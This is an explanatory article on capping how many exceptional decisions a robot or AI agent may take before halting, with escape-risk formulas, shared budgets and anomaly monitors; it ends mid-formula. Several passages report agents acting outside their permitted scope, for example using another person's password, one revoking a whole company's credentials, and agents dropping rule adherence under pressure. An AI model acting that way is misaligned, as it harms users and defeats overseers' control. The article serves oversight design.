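# Limiting How Many Exceptional Decisions an Autonomous System May Take Before It Must Stop

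## What it means to cap a system's exceptional decisions

A cap on exceptional decisions limits how many an automated system may take before it must stop and wait for a person. An exceptional decision is one that the system's rules mark as high-risk, irreversible, or outside the conditions its designers built it for. The cap may be a number of decisions or a total weight, with more serious decisions using up more of the allowance. European law imposes a limit of this kind on trading software, Google's engineers apply a related one to changes in online services, and researchers have proposed others for AI agents, programs that use a language model to carry out tasks with software tools.

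The operator of an imaginary delivery robot lets it make up to five unplanned road crossings a day. When roadworks block the mapped crossing, the robot may pick another place to cross. Starship, a real company that runs delivery robots on pavements, in effect allows no unplanned crossings. It maps the crossing points in an area before service begins. Its robots cross only at those points, and if in doubt they do not cross. In *Autonomous Delivery Moves Into the Mainstream* (2026), the company reported a fleet of more than 3,000 robots and over 125,000 crossings a day, or about 40 per robot.

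### The six parts of a cap

Even a rule this simple must specify six things, starting with what counts as an exceptional decision. Crossings are sensible to count because Starship describes them as the most complex task its robots face, with fast vehicles approaching from several directions. "Unplanned" here means "missing from the map", so a robot that uses an unmapped zebra crossing has made an unplanned crossing, even though the road is marked. Any such rule will sometimes count wrongly. If a drifting position signal places the robot ten metres from the mapped point it is using, the counter records a false alarm, which is an ordinary decision wrongly counted as exceptional.

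Someone or something must also count the exceptional decisions. If the robot's own navigation software keeps the count, the same fault can make a crossing go wrong and leave it uncounted, because a robot that wrongly locates itself at a mapped point will record nothing. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, 2026) presents a cap for groups of AI agents and puts the counter in a separate layer of software beneath them. The agents never supply the weight of their own actions, and the counter gives any action it cannot identify the highest weight among the kinds it might be.

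A cap can apply to one machine or to a group. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026), which presents a framework for military AI agents, gives the example of a mission with eight surveillance drones. Each drone has an allowance of 5 units, but the group has 25 rather than 40, so the group can reach its limit while every drone is still within its own.

The window is the period or task over which exceptional decisions are counted before the count resets to zero. For the robot, it is one day. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler point out that short windows limit sudden bursts, while long windows limit slow campaigns. If the window starts and ends at a fixed time, however, the robot can make five unplanned crossings just before midnight and five more just after.

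The limit is five. A weighted version would be more like Sahoo's, which gives every action a score between 0 and 1 and adds up the scores. A quiet lane might then add a fifth as much to the robot's total as a four-lane road.

When the system reaches the limit, it halts, meaning it stops automatically and cannot lift the stop itself. The halt brings the robot into a safe state, here standing on the pavement clear of the kerb. A fallback, which is a simpler controller, procedure or person, then does the work while the system is stopped. Starship already has a fallback. According to its *What happens when a person who is blind*, when a robot stops for any reason, a remote assistant receives a notice and can steer the robot through its cameras.

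The timing of the halt affects what the system can still do. Sahoo's agents pause as soon as the running total reaches the limit, whereas Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's system refuses only an action that would push the total over it. With a limit of five unplanned crossings, Sahoo's rule stops the robot after the fifth, possibly across the road from its customer. Under Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's rule, the robot keeps delivering along mapped routes and stops only if it needs a sixth.

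The last part of a cap is the reset, which restores the allowance and lets the system run again, and the authority to perform it. That authority might belong to the remote assistant on shift or to an engineer, or the reset might run on a timer with no one in charge of it. In Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's design, the person in charge cannot raise the ordinary limit but can issue a separate, recorded allowance for the extra actions, so that anyone who later reads the accounts can tell approved risk from unapproved risk.

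### Permission checks, rate limits and kill switches

Operators already have other means of restraining a machine, and three of them are easy to confuse with a cap.

A permission check judges one action at a time. In *Smart Choices*, the robotaxi company Motional describes such a check, in which remote staff review and verify the vehicle's proposed way through a tricky spot. A careful reviewer might approve each of the robot's unplanned crossings. The sixth might be no more dangerous than the first, so the check would give no reason to refuse it, but a cap would because it also counts the previous five.

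Mohammadi and Bindschaedler make the same point with an example of fifty purchasing agents. Each agent may place orders of up to $50,000, and the firm can tolerate $250,000 of unprotected exposure in a day. When a supplier's price jumps, all fifty agents buy, and the firm exceeds its limit even though every order passes its own check.

A rate limit slows a system without stopping it. If the robot had to wait twenty minutes between unplanned crossings, it could still make 72 of them every day. The line between rate limits and caps is not always sharp. An allowance of five exceptional decisions a minute that refills by itself is a rate limit, even if its owner calls it a cap.

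A kill switch stops the system completely, but only if a person notices that something is wrong and presses it. This is demanding for remote staff who supervise many machines. Rojas (2026) reports in *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone* that Woowa Brothers, which runs delivery robots in Seoul, now has one operator supervising more than 20 robots, up from two or three. A cap works even when the operator is looking at another screen. However, an operator can use a kill switch against a danger that nobody thought to count.

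An operator can use all of these together. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026) propose in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, their survey of AI agents that run computer networks, that each level of autonomy should have its own execution budgets, in addition to its own permitted tools, independent checks and duties to undo changes.

### Two reasons for counting

Small risks add up when a system makes many exceptional decisions. Suppose an unplanned crossing ends in a collision once in ten thousand times. Most people would accept that risk for a single crossing, but a fleet of 3,000 robots that each used up a daily allowance of five would make 15,000 unplanned crossings, and its operator should expect one or two collisions a day. Bouke (2026), in *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, similarly treats an AI agent's work as a series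 of attempts, any of which may end in success, in a safe stop, or in an action outside the agent's permitted scope. Whatever the odds at each attempt, allowing more attempts never lowers the chance that the agent will act outside that scope.

The other reason is that a run of exceptions can signal unfamiliar conditions. A robot that normally needs one unplanned crossing a week and has needed five in one morning has probably met something new, such as a closed street, an outdated map or a failing sensor. Engineers call a situation out-of-distribution when it is unlike the data on which a model was trained or tested. Such a situation can look ordinary. A co-founder of Serve Robotics, another maker of delivery robots, told Fortune (2025) that the very cautious programming that suited Los Angeles traffic was a poor fit for Miami Beach, where drivers tend to cruise. A day's count of hesitations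 at the kerb might reveal that mismatch, though no single hesitation would.

Some evidence from AI agents suggests that exceptions cluster where something is wrong with the task. Bouke calculates, from figures that developers published about their own agents, that agents coordinated outside their permitted scope about 47 times as often on tasks they never solved as on tasks they solved. This is a correlation in developers' own incident data, so it cannot show that the unsolved tasks caused the breaches. It is consistent with the idea that a system that keeps needing exceptions may be attempting something it cannot do within its rules, in which case allowing more exceptions would lead to more attempts at the same obstacle.

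The two reasons can lead to different limits. An operator worried about accumulated harm should base the cap on the number of collisions the town will tolerate, which for a slow, light robot on quiet streets might allow fifty crossings a day. A cap meant to detect trouble should sit just above the ordinary rate. If a robot averages one unplanned crossing a week, even a third in one day suggests that something may be wrong.

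### Explanation before the reset

Many caps reset when the window ends. The robot gets five new crossings at midnight, whether or not anyone has found out why it used up the old ones. If the cause is a footpath that the city has closed until spring, the robot will use up its allowance there again the next day. Over a year, such a cap permits 1,825 unplanned crossings without requiring anyone to investigate the cause.

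An explanation budget is a cap that resets only after a person has received and accepted an account of the decisions already taken. For the robot, the account might give the place and time of each crossing, the reason the mapped route failed, and what the operator has since changed. The reset depends on someone understanding the cause rather than on the date. The robot can therefore never accumulate more than five unaccounted-for crossings, however long it runs.

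That advantage depends entirely on the remote assistant reviewing each account carefully before accepting it. If the assistant approves every account within a minute, the robot has no daily limit, which is worse than the midnight rule. A cautious operator could require both an accepted account and the end of the window.

Existing schemes come close to this but do not fully combine waiting with analysis. Under Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services*, a team freezes most changes to an unreliable service until its record recovers or the month resets, so the team only has to wait. Google's *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) also requires a written analysis of causes when one incident uses more than 20 percent of a four-week allowance, but the freeze ends when the service is back on target, even if the analysis is unfinished.

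Sahoo also has both elements. A person must re-authorise an agent that has used up its allowance, and a root-cause review is mandatory once a score for the quality of human control drops below 0.6. That score is the lowest of six measures, one of which is the share of the allowance remaining, so using more than 40 percent of the allowance is enough to trigger a review. In Sahoo's example mission, however, the review takes place after the drones have returned to normal operation.

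### What the devices are called

"Explanation budget" is not a standard term, and nobody appears to have coined it for a rule that halts a machine. Where the phrase occurs in research, it means something else. In *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It* (2026), which concerns neural networks that work on graphs, the explanation budget limits how much of the graph an explanation may mark as important.

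Similar devices go by other names. An error budget is the amount of failure that an online service may show before its engineers must stop releasing changes, though the service itself keeps running. Sahoo uses "irreversibility budget" for a running total of actions that are hard to undo. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler credit Sahoo's use but apply the name to the loss that would remain after every attempt at recovery. In the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), an execution throttle disables a trading system after a set number of repeated executions. A denial limit stops an AI agent once a safety check has refused a set number of its requests. These devices count different things, and evidence about one applies to another only as far as the six parts match.

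### Availability against accumulated risk

Every halt reduces a system's availability, the share of time in which it is doing its job. Availability matters greatly to a delivery business because it limits how many deliveries each robot can make. Valentin Naidja, a senior vice-president at Starship, told Axios for *A new class of delivery bots heads to campus* (2026), "The whole game is, like, how many deliveries can you do per robot?" He gave 15 a day as an example. A robot that halts halfway through such a day, with nobody free to reset it, makes seven or eight.

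Lowering the limit reduces accumulated risk but leaves more robots idle. False alarms worsen this tradeoff because they count toward the limit even when there was no danger. Conditions that affect many robots at once also worsen it. Heavy snow, for example, could push twenty robots to their limits in the same hour, leaving them all waiting for the same remote assistant.

Halting the system does not remove all danger. A stationary robot can block a pavement, and the person who takes over can make mistakes. After a Coco Robotics robot crashed at a bus shelter, a company vice-president blamed poor light and a remote operator's decision to steer it through the shelter, according to GRASP Lab's *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say*.

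Operators who dislike idle robots will be tempted to leave the limit unchanged and speed up the reset. This gets the robots working again sooner, but each reset also restores the full allowance. An operator who sets the limit at five and resets it four times in a day has permitted twenty-five unplanned crossings.

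## How risk accumulates and how large a cap can be

Suppose a software agent maintains a company's customer database, and its operator treats every bulk deletion as an exceptional decision. One such deletion in a thousand destroys records that the company needs. A single deletion is then harmless with probability 0.999, and twenty independent ones are all harmless with probability 0.999^20, or about 98 percent. A cap of 20 therefore leaves a 2 percent chance of at least one harm. In general, if each decision does harm with probability p, the chance of at least one harm in n independent decisions is

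1 − (1 − p)^n

If each decision independently has probability p of going wrong, the chance that at least one of n decisions goes wrong is 1 − (1 − p)^n. When this risk is small, it is close to n × p, so twenty decisions at one in a thousand each carry a combined risk of about 2 percent. An operator can also start from a tolerable risk and solve for n. At the same p, a tolerance of 5 percent allows 51 decisions and a tolerance of 1 percent allows 10.

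These figures are only as accurate as the estimate of p, which is hard to measure when harm is rare. To be 95 percent confident that p is no higher than 0.001, the operator needs about 3,000 trial deletions with no harm. At 20 a day, that takes 150 days.

### Risk beyond the window

If the allowance of 20 returns every morning, the agent may make 7,300 deletions in a year. The chance of at least one harm over the year is above 99.9 percent, and the operator should expect about seven harms. This can happen even when the cap works as designed, because it limits each day's risk to 2 percent but does not limit the number of days. To keep the risk for the whole year to 2 percent, the operator would have to allow only 20 deletions a year or reduce the risk of each deletion to about one in 360,000.

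A rolling window, which always covers the most recent 24 hours, prevents the system from using two days' allowances around midnight. Google Cloud (2018) recommended rolling windows for error budgets because, with a fixed period, a team's reaction to an outage depends on the date it happens. Switching to a rolling window removes bursts but barely changes the yearly total.

A reset lowers the risk in the next window only if someone has fixed something in between. This is the arithmetic case for an explanation budget. If each day's review removed a tenth of the remaining risk per deletion, which is optimistic, the chance of any harm over the year would be about 18 percent. If the reviews changed nothing, however careful they were, it would be above 99.9 percent.

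### Bouke's competing-hazards model

The simple formula leaves out the other ways a run can end. An agent that finishes its task on the second attempt never takes the risk of a third. Bouke accounts for this by treating the possible endings as competing outcomes.

Suppose an agent needs a file it cannot find. On each attempt, it may get the file by a permitted route, report that it cannot do the task, or do something that has an effect outside its permitted scope, such as using another person's password. Bouke calls this last outcome an escape. If none of these happens, including when the environment blocks an out-of-scope attempt, the agent tries again.

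Each ending has a hazard, meaning the chance that it happens at a given attempt if the run has lasted that long. Call the hazards s for completion, g for safe stopping and e for escape, and let h be their sum. The run survives each attempt with probability 1 − h, so the chance of an escape at exactly attempt t is (1 − h)^(t − 1) × e. Adding these up over a cap of K attempts gives

F(K) = (e/h) × [1 − (1 − h)^K]

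With e = 0.01, s = 0.05 and g = 0.04, h is 0.10. The chance of escape is 1 percent at the first attempt, 0.9 percent at the second and 0.81 percent at the third, since fewer and fewer runs are still going. The total reaches 4.7 percent after six attempts and 5.2 percent after seven, so an operator who tolerates 5 percent can allow six. Bouke also gives the answer directly. For a tolerance ε, the largest cap is

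ln(1 − εh/e) / ln(1 − h), rounded down

Here that is ln(0.5)/ln(0.9), or 6.58, which rounds down to 6. If the tolerance is at least e/h, no cap is needed, because even an unlimited run stays within it.

The table applies these formulas to some variations on the example.

| Case | Escape (e) | Completion (s) | Safe stop (g) | Chance of escape with no cap | Largest cap at 5% tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
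| Worked example | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 10% | 6 |
| No safe stopping | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0 | 17% | 5 |
| Impossible task | 0.01 | 0 | 0.04 | 20% | 5 |
| Impossible task, no safe stopping | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 5 |
| Half the escape hazard | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 5.3% | 30 |
| Twice the escape hazard | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 18% | 2 |

Removing safe stopping lowers the cap only from 6 to 5. Few runs end within so few attempts, so the cap depends almost entirely on the escape hazard. Safe stopping matters much more in long runs. On an impossible task, an agent that never gives up will eventually escape, while one that stops safely on 4 percent of attempts has a 20 percent chance of ever escaping, even with no cap.

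The last two rows show how sensitive a cap set by formula is to the escape hazard. Halving the hazard raises the cap fivefold, and doubling it cuts the cap to 2. An operator who estimated e at 0.01 when it was 0.02 would allow six attempts and run a 9 percent risk instead of 5.

Bouke splits the escape hazard e into the chance that the agent attempts something out of scope and the chance that the environment lets the attempt succeed, so halving either one halves e. The operator often controls the environment but not the agent, so removing a stray password may reduce risk more than tightening the cap. A monitor that stops the run adds another way for it to end before an escape, whereas a monitor that only records leaves F(K) unchanged.

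### Twenty agents at once

If twenty agents each work under a cap of 6 and their runs are independent, the chance that at least one escapes is 1 − (1 − 0.047)^20, or about 62 percent. No smaller cap per agent brings this down to 5 percent, because even one attempt each gives an 18 percent chance. A shared allowance of five attempts among all twenty agents keeps the chance to at most 5 percent. In simulations by Mohammadi and Bindschaedler, checking each agent separately let a fleet exceed its limit by up to 48 times, while a shared account kept every correctly charged run within the limit.

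It is doubtful that agents sharing a model, a task or an environment escape independently of one another. Without independence, Bouke notes, the chance of at least one escape can lie anywhere between a single agent's chance and the sum of all the agents' chances, here between 4.7 and 94 percent. The expected number of escapes is about 0.94 in every case. If escapes are correlated, they therefore happen on fewer days, but more agents escape on each of those days on average.

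Agents can also pass errors to one another. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which hostile content in shared files reached 60 to 80 percent of the agents. *The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) proposes tracking k, the average number of further failures that one failure sets off. While k stays below one, each initial failure leads to an average of 1/(1 − k) failures, counting itself, which is two when k is 0.5 and ten when k is 0.9. An operator who sizes a cap for twenty agents as if they fail independently omits this multiplier.

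### Whether the risk per attempt stays constant

When hazards are constant, a cap reduces completions as well as escapes. In the worked example, an agent with no cap finishes half its tasks and escapes in a tenth of them. A cap of 6 cuts escapes to 4.7 percent and completions to 23 percent, and it leaves 53 percent of runs unfinished, for a person or a fallback to handle. There is one escape for every five completions whatever the cap. A cap improves that ratio only if later attempts are more dangerous, relative to their chance of success, than earlier ones.

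It matters how the hazard changes during a run. Most of the evidence concerns ordinary task failure, which may not follow the same pattern as escape. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that the hazard of failure is constant. Each agent would then have a half-life, which is the length of task, measured by the time a person would need, at which it succeeds half the time. A constant hazard also implies that the agent succeeds 80 percent of the time on tasks about a third as long as its half-life.

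Ord gave up the idea of a constant hazard in 2026, after later fits suggested that the hazard declines as a task goes on. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, shows that success rates on tasks of different lengths cannot support that conclusion either. If half of all tasks are hard, with a hazard of 1.9 percent per attempt, and half are easy, with a hazard of 0.1 percent, the average hazard at the first attempt is 1 percent. By the hundredth attempt, most runs on hard tasks have already failed, and the average among the surviving runs is below 0.4 percent, although no task has become safer. A cap based on such averages would be too high on a day when most of the tasks were hard.

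Zhao also tested whether a step is as risky in a long task as in a short one. Qwen3-8B, an open model, worked through chains of simple arithmetic in which every step was checkable. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task ended there, but in 573 of 800 when the same chain continued to step 48. On this model, the longer lists of numbers in the prompt explained most of the gap. A second model showed a larger gap, of 31.5 percentage points, on chains of 48 and 96 steps. Both were small models on an artificial task, but the results suggest that a hazard measured in short trials may be too low to use when setting a cap for long jobs.

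The risk per step fell over time in a much larger experiment, described in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026). Agents were offered a small reward at once or a larger one for waiting 20 steps. Across 84,540 runs, 6.2 percent of agents took the small reward at the first step and 17.6 percent took it at some point. If the risk had stayed at its first-step level, about 72 percent would have taken it. The models were older ones such as GPT-4o-mini, and some took the small reward early far more often than others, so part of the decline may be the mixture effect that Zhao describes. Where most of the risk falls on the first attempt, lowering a cap from 20 to 6 achieves little, and a permission check on that attempt would achieve more.

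Mistakes, by contrast, raise the hazard. Wang and colleagues cite figures for a coding agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5 percent of the time, but only 57.2 percent of the time after a failed edit. Some of that difference could arise because harder tasks make both the first failure and the next more likely. Better evidence that mistakes cause further mistakes comes from other experiments they cite, in which researchers inserted errors into a model's earlier output and its later accuracy fell.

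Wang and colleagues model a run as clean, contaminated by an error, or permanently failed. With invented but plausible rates, a run that never recovers from contamination has about a 10 percent chance of surviving 100 steps. If it has a one-in-four chance of recovering at each contaminated step, its chance of survival rises to about 60 percent. A halt can provide that recovery if the reviewer finds and removes the error before restoring the allowance. Otherwise, the agent resumes work still contaminated.

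### Agents that know the cap is near

Bouke's formula for the largest cap also assumes that the agent behaves the same way whether it has five attempts left or one. If it does not, hazards measured under one cap cannot be applied to another.

Agents respond to a visible limit. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (2025) reports that agents with a running count of their remaining tool calls chose different strategies for high and low budgets, and got better results with fewer resources. This is encouraging, although the limit was on resource use, not danger. A more capable agent does not necessarily judge its limit well. In *BAGEN*, Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked agents to predict how much more budget a task would need and to raise an alert when they were unlikely to finish. Skill at this correlated only weakly with the agents' general ability, at about 0.35.

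Scarcity may also make an agent less careful. Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, gave agents tasks in which a rule conflicted with the goal, such as meeting a deadline that required a flight when flying was banned. Under high pressure, GPT-4o's adherence to its constraints fell from 71 to 55 percent, while its task success rose from 61 to 69 percent. Jiang and Tang list short step budgets among the sources of such pressure, but they did not isolate the effect of a cap running out, and the models they tested are no longer current.

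A small change in the agent's behavior near the cap can upset the calculation. Suppose the escape hazard in the worked example jumps from 1 to 5 percent on the last permitted attempt. A cap of 6 then carries a 7 percent risk. Lowering the cap to 3 reduces the risk only to 6 percent, because the dangerous last attempt still comes, only sooner. The rule that a larger cap never reduces the chance of escape also fails here, since a larger cap might put less pressure on the agent at every attempt.

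Hiding the remaining allowance might prevent a last-minute rush. Jiang and Tang found that keeping signs of urgency from the agent's planning component reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's loss of adherence from 22 to 13 percentage points. But an agent must see its allowance to save it for the decisions that need it most. Few published evaluations state whether the agent knew its limit. Bouke proposes running the same tasks under several caps, both with the cap hidden and with it disclosed.

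### Error budgets for decisions

A plain count gives the same weight to deleting one record and to deleting a million. It may encourage an agent to bundle its actions, since one large deletion uses less of the allowance than ten small ones. One alternative is to count failures instead of decisions, as software operators do. In Thurgood's policy for Google, a service that aims for 99.9 percent of requests to succeed and receives a million requests in four weeks has an error budget of 1,000 failed requests.

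Telukunta and colleagues apply the same sum to an agent's decisions:

error budget = (1 − target) × number of decisions

An agent that makes 20,000 decisions a month with a target of 99.5 percent correct is allowed 100 errors. Invented actions, breaches of scope or policy, and cost overruns all count as errors. Telukunta and colleagues tie the agent's autonomy to how much of this error budget remains. The operator widens autonomy while ample budget remains, sends more decisions to human review as errors use it up, and stops widening autonomy once it is gone. The rule requires only that autonomy never rise as the budget shrinks, and does not specify how steeply it should fall. Their three empirical studies classify published incidents, tools and deployments, and so do not test whether the rule reduces harm.

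Reducing the budget gradually avoids the sudden stop of a hard cap, under which an agent works freely until its last permitted decision. But it is a weak defence against rare disasters, because the budget shrinks only after someone notices an error, and by then the records may be gone. The budget also grows with traffic. If the agent's workload rises tenfold, the budget allows 1,000 mistakes a month instead of 100, and a large number of easy decisions can make room for failures on the hard ones.

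### Charging for risk in advance

A third approach assigns each action a toll before it happens. In Chen (2026), *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, the toll applies to every action with outside effects and equals the risk of carrying it out minus the risk of a safe default. The default for sending an email is saving a draft, and the default for deleting a database table is logging the proposal. The contract fixes these defaults in advance so that an operator cannot pick the one that makes the toll look smallest. An action that reduces risk has a toll of zero and does not offset the tolls of other actions.

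Chen's pricing also keeps an agent from lowering its total charge by splitting a large action into smaller ones. Each charge is the amount set for total exposure after the action minus the amount set for total exposure before it, so the intermediate amounts cancel out. If the amount for a total exposure of x thousand dollars is x squared, one payment of $10,000 uses 100 units. Ten payments of $1,000 use 1, 3, 5 and so on up to 19, which also add up to 100. This works only within one account. An agent that can open a new session or act through a proxy can start again at the lowest charges unless the designer links the accounts.

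Exact tolls are too slow to compute for every action, so Chen's system uses a cautious upper estimate. It carries out an action only if the estimate fits within the remaining budget, and then subtracts the estimate from that budget. Otherwise it blocks the action, substitutes the safe default or asks a person. Chen's companion paper, *Insuring Every Action* (2026), implements this gate in working software.

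Chen proves that the true tolls of all executed actions total at most the starting budget, with probability at least equal to the confidence in the estimates. Suppose the budget is 100 units and the agent proposes actions with charges of 40, 35, 30 and 20. The first two go ahead and leave 25, so the gate refuses the charge of 30 and accepts the charge of 20, for a total of 95. The total can never exceed 100, because no charge is negative and the gate refuses any charge larger than what remains. If every estimate is at least as high as the true toll, the true tolls cannot exceed 100 either.

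The budget limits the risk the agent takes on, but it does not limit how much the company can lose. Suppose a payment has a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $10,000, and the safe default loses nothing. If the price is the average loss, each payment costs $10 and a $100 budget covers ten. There is about a 1 percent chance that at least one of the ten goes wrong, which would lose at least a hundred times the budget. Chen's preferred measure of risk gives rare, large losses a price above their average, but a higher price still does not cap the loss itself.

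The theorem also does not show that an agent with tolls does better than one without them. Chen explains that the agent may have no safer substitute for an action with a high toll and may refuse to act. Tolls can also push it towards choices with worse consequences elsewhere, and a penalty on each step does not necessarily improve the whole run.

Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, use "risk budget" more loosely, to mean limits on the current risk from a system's data, hardware and models. They infer that risk continually from the system's behaviour. One component may exceed its own limit as long as the total stays within bounds. Estimated risk can fall again without a reset, whereas Chen's budget only shrinks until it is reset, so the *CENTRY* budget does not limit how much risk the system takes on over time.

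Chen's guarantee depends most on the upper estimates being high enough for every action the gate considers. Standard methods can set these estimates from past cases if future cases resemble them. That condition can fail when the agent changes its behaviour in response to the charges, and Chen leaves the general problem open. The condition is also least likely to hold for exceptional decisions, many of which are exceptional because the system has met few cases like them.

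## Recognising which decisions are exceptional

A cap limits only the decisions that someone or something recognises as exceptional. If a system takes fifty dangerous decisions but marks only two as exceptional, it uses only two units of its allowance. Designers can identify exceptional decisions by listing ordinary conditions and actions in advance, by having the model estimate its own uncertainty, or by adding a separate detector that scores how unusual the situation looks.

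### Declared conditions

A written list is the easiest of these to inspect. Regulators of automated vehicles use one, called an operational design domain, to set out where and when a vehicle may drive itself. *SecODD* (Kang, Yun and Choi, 2026) proposes such a list for software agents that defend computer networks. It covers the assets an agent may touch, the times when it may act, the sensitivity of the data, and the responses it may use. In the paper's example, the agent may isolate a test machine on its own, but it needs two people's approval to isolate a customer-facing service, and it may not revoke a whole organisation's credentials.

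The agent works in one of four states. In the first, it can only advise. In the second, it can take actions that it can quickly undo. In the third, it can take high-impact actions that a person reviews afterwards. In the fourth, it has been halted and can do almost nothing.

Kang and colleagues test the scheme on an imaginary account lockout. Maintenance puts a company's clocks out of sync, and many legitimate logins fail because one-time login codes depend on the clock. An agent with too much authority mistakes the failures for an attack with stolen passwords and revokes everyone's credentials. The audit finds that clock drift during maintenance lay outside the declared conditions and that the agent escalated to a person only after acting. It therefore suspends the agent's authority to take high-impact actions. In future, a clock fault or a maintenance flag would force the agent into the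 advisory or halted state.

This amounts to a cap of one, because the agent loses its authority after a single action outside the declared conditions. That is too late to help the people already locked out. Simply counting exceptional decisions would have worked no better, since the agent locked out the whole company with one decision. Kang and colleagues say one cause was that nothing limited how much a single action could affect.

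Their other scenario shows how lists typically fail. An agent sees a mass renaming of files on an important server, a common sign of ransomware, and cuts the server off. The renaming was part of an approved data migration, which nobody had added to the list of declared conditions. An auditor can later class the action as out of bounds, but a counter that checked it against the list at the time might not have counted it. They propose, among other remedies, suspending the agent after repeated false positives on the same class of critical asset. This is also a cap, but they do not say how many false positives it should allow. They worked through both scenarios on paper and did not measure a deployed system.

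### The model's own uncertainty

A model may detect trouble that is not on any list. *Functional Uncertainty in Real-Time Safety-Critical Systems* (Baruah, Burns and Griffin, 2022) describes a vehicle that repeatedly checks its path for hazards. Each component that reports a clear path also reports its uncertainty, and the vehicle multiplies these figures until the product falls below a target. If that does not happen before a deadline, an emergency handler takes over.

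If two components each report a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is one in a million only if their errors are independent. Fog that misleads both could leave the true chance near one in a thousand, yet an operator who counted handovers to the emergency handler would record no exceptional decision.

Self-reported uncertainty fails most often when a system is confident but wrong. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of detecting wrong solutions from a language model solving mathematics problems. One monitor used the probability the model gave to the least likely piece of text in each step. The other used scores from a separate model trained to check mathematical steps. With both set to allow false alarms on about 30 percent of correct solutions, the monitor using the separate model caught over 90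 percent of the wrong ones, while the one using the model's own probabilities caught about half. The model was Mistral-7B, which is small and old, so the gap may be different for current systems. *KnowRL*, a 2025 paper on training models to judge their own limits, also starts from the observation that language models' judgement of what they know is persistently unstable.

### A separate score for unfamiliar situations

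An external detector may recognise an exceptional decision even when the model is wrongly confident. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) describes a detector that learns only from healthy runs, which is useful where failures are too rare to learn from. It predicts what an agent's next step will look like and adds up its prediction errors during the run, using far less computation than a single call to the model.

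Such a score measures how unfamiliar a situation is, which is only loosely related to how dangerous it is. A harmless new file format may score high, and a fraudulent invoice may score low because it looks like every other invoice.

The detector also needs a threshold, but a fixed one goes out of date as ordinary conditions change. Some monitors therefore raise their threshold after each alarm and lower it slightly after each quiet step, which keeps the long-run alarm rate on target. Atarmla (2026) proves in *The Price of Self-Calibration* that this threshold adapts to slow faults as well as to harmless change. If a fault causes a sudden, lasting jump in the score, the monitor raises a fixed number of extra alarms and then returns to its normal alarm rate, even though the fault is still present.

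This is a serious problem for a cap. Suppose the target is 1 percent of 10,000 daily decisions, and the threshold moves by 0.05 units for each alarm above target. The monitor raises about 100 alarms a day when nothing is wrong. If a fault pushes the score up by 0.1 units a day, Atarmla's formula gives two extra alarms a day, however far the score has drifted. After a month of steady deterioration, the operator would still see only about 102 alarms a day.

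A better detector cannot fully solve this problem. Atarmla shows that if a monitor must tolerate harmless drift up to a certain speed, such drift can hide a fault moving up to twice as fast, whatever method the monitor uses.

### How false alarms use up the allowance

Even a detector that looks accurate can make a cap unworkable when exceptional decisions are rare. Suppose a system takes 10,000 decisions a day, of which 10 are exceptional. The detector catches 90 percent of those and wrongly marks 1 percent of the ordinary ones, so each day it counts 9 real exceptions and about 100 false alarms. If these arrive evenly through the day, a cap of 20 halts the system after about 4.4 hours, when it has counted only one or two real exceptions.

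| Real exceptions detected | Ordinary decisions wrongly marked | Counted per day | Of which false alarms | Average time to reach a cap of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 109 | 100 | 4.4 hours |
| 100% | 1% | 110 | 100 | 4.4 hours |
| 90% | 0.5% | 59 | 50 | 8.1 hours |
| 90% | 0.1% | 19 | 10 | 25 hours |

Catching every exceptional decision would make almost no difference here, because nearly all of the count comes from ordinary decisions flagged by mistake. Cutting false alarms tenfold would help far more, but the count would still reach 20 by chance on about two days in five.

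The operator could instead raise the cap to 120, which leaves room for the usual false alarms. But the system would then keep running even if real exceptions doubled to 20 a day, the kind of change the cap was meant to catch, because the count would rise only to about 118.

Published accuracy figures can hide this problem because they often measure how well a detector ranks dangerous cases above safe ones. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) notes that earlier work on AI agents found that a detector can rank cases well without producing useful first alerts at low false-alarm rates. In the example, a detector could rank a real exception above 99 percent of ordinary decisions and still rank about 100 ordinary decisions higher.

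Some monitors judge a whole run instead of each decision, which gives them fewer chances to be wrong. *Learn then Bet* (2026) presents a monitor that learns when to stop a coding agent. On a standard set of software-repair tasks, with a small open model, it reduced the text the agent read and wrote by 34 percent. It also interrupted 13.6 percent of the runs it should have left alone. That rate may be acceptable when an interruption only saves computing costs, but the interruptions would take up a lot of people's time if someone had to restore the agent's allowance after each one.

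### Calibrating a detector against recorded failures

An operator who knows how many failures a detector misses can allow for them when setting the cap. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) shows how to bound that number for a robot that depends on a camera. In its main example, a simulated aircraft taxis along a runway while a neural network estimates the aircraft's position from images. The network was trained only on clear mornings, and its estimates go badly wrong in heavy rain or snow.

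The method starts with trial runs in which the true position is known. For each run in which the network's error exceeds a set tolerance, the engineers record the anomaly score at the moment that first happens. This gives a collection of scores from real failures. In service, the monitor compares each new score with the collection. With a tolerance δ of 5 percent, it raises an alarm unless more than about 95 percent of the recorded failures had higher scores. The chance that it misses a failure is then at most

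δ + 1/(N + 1) + D

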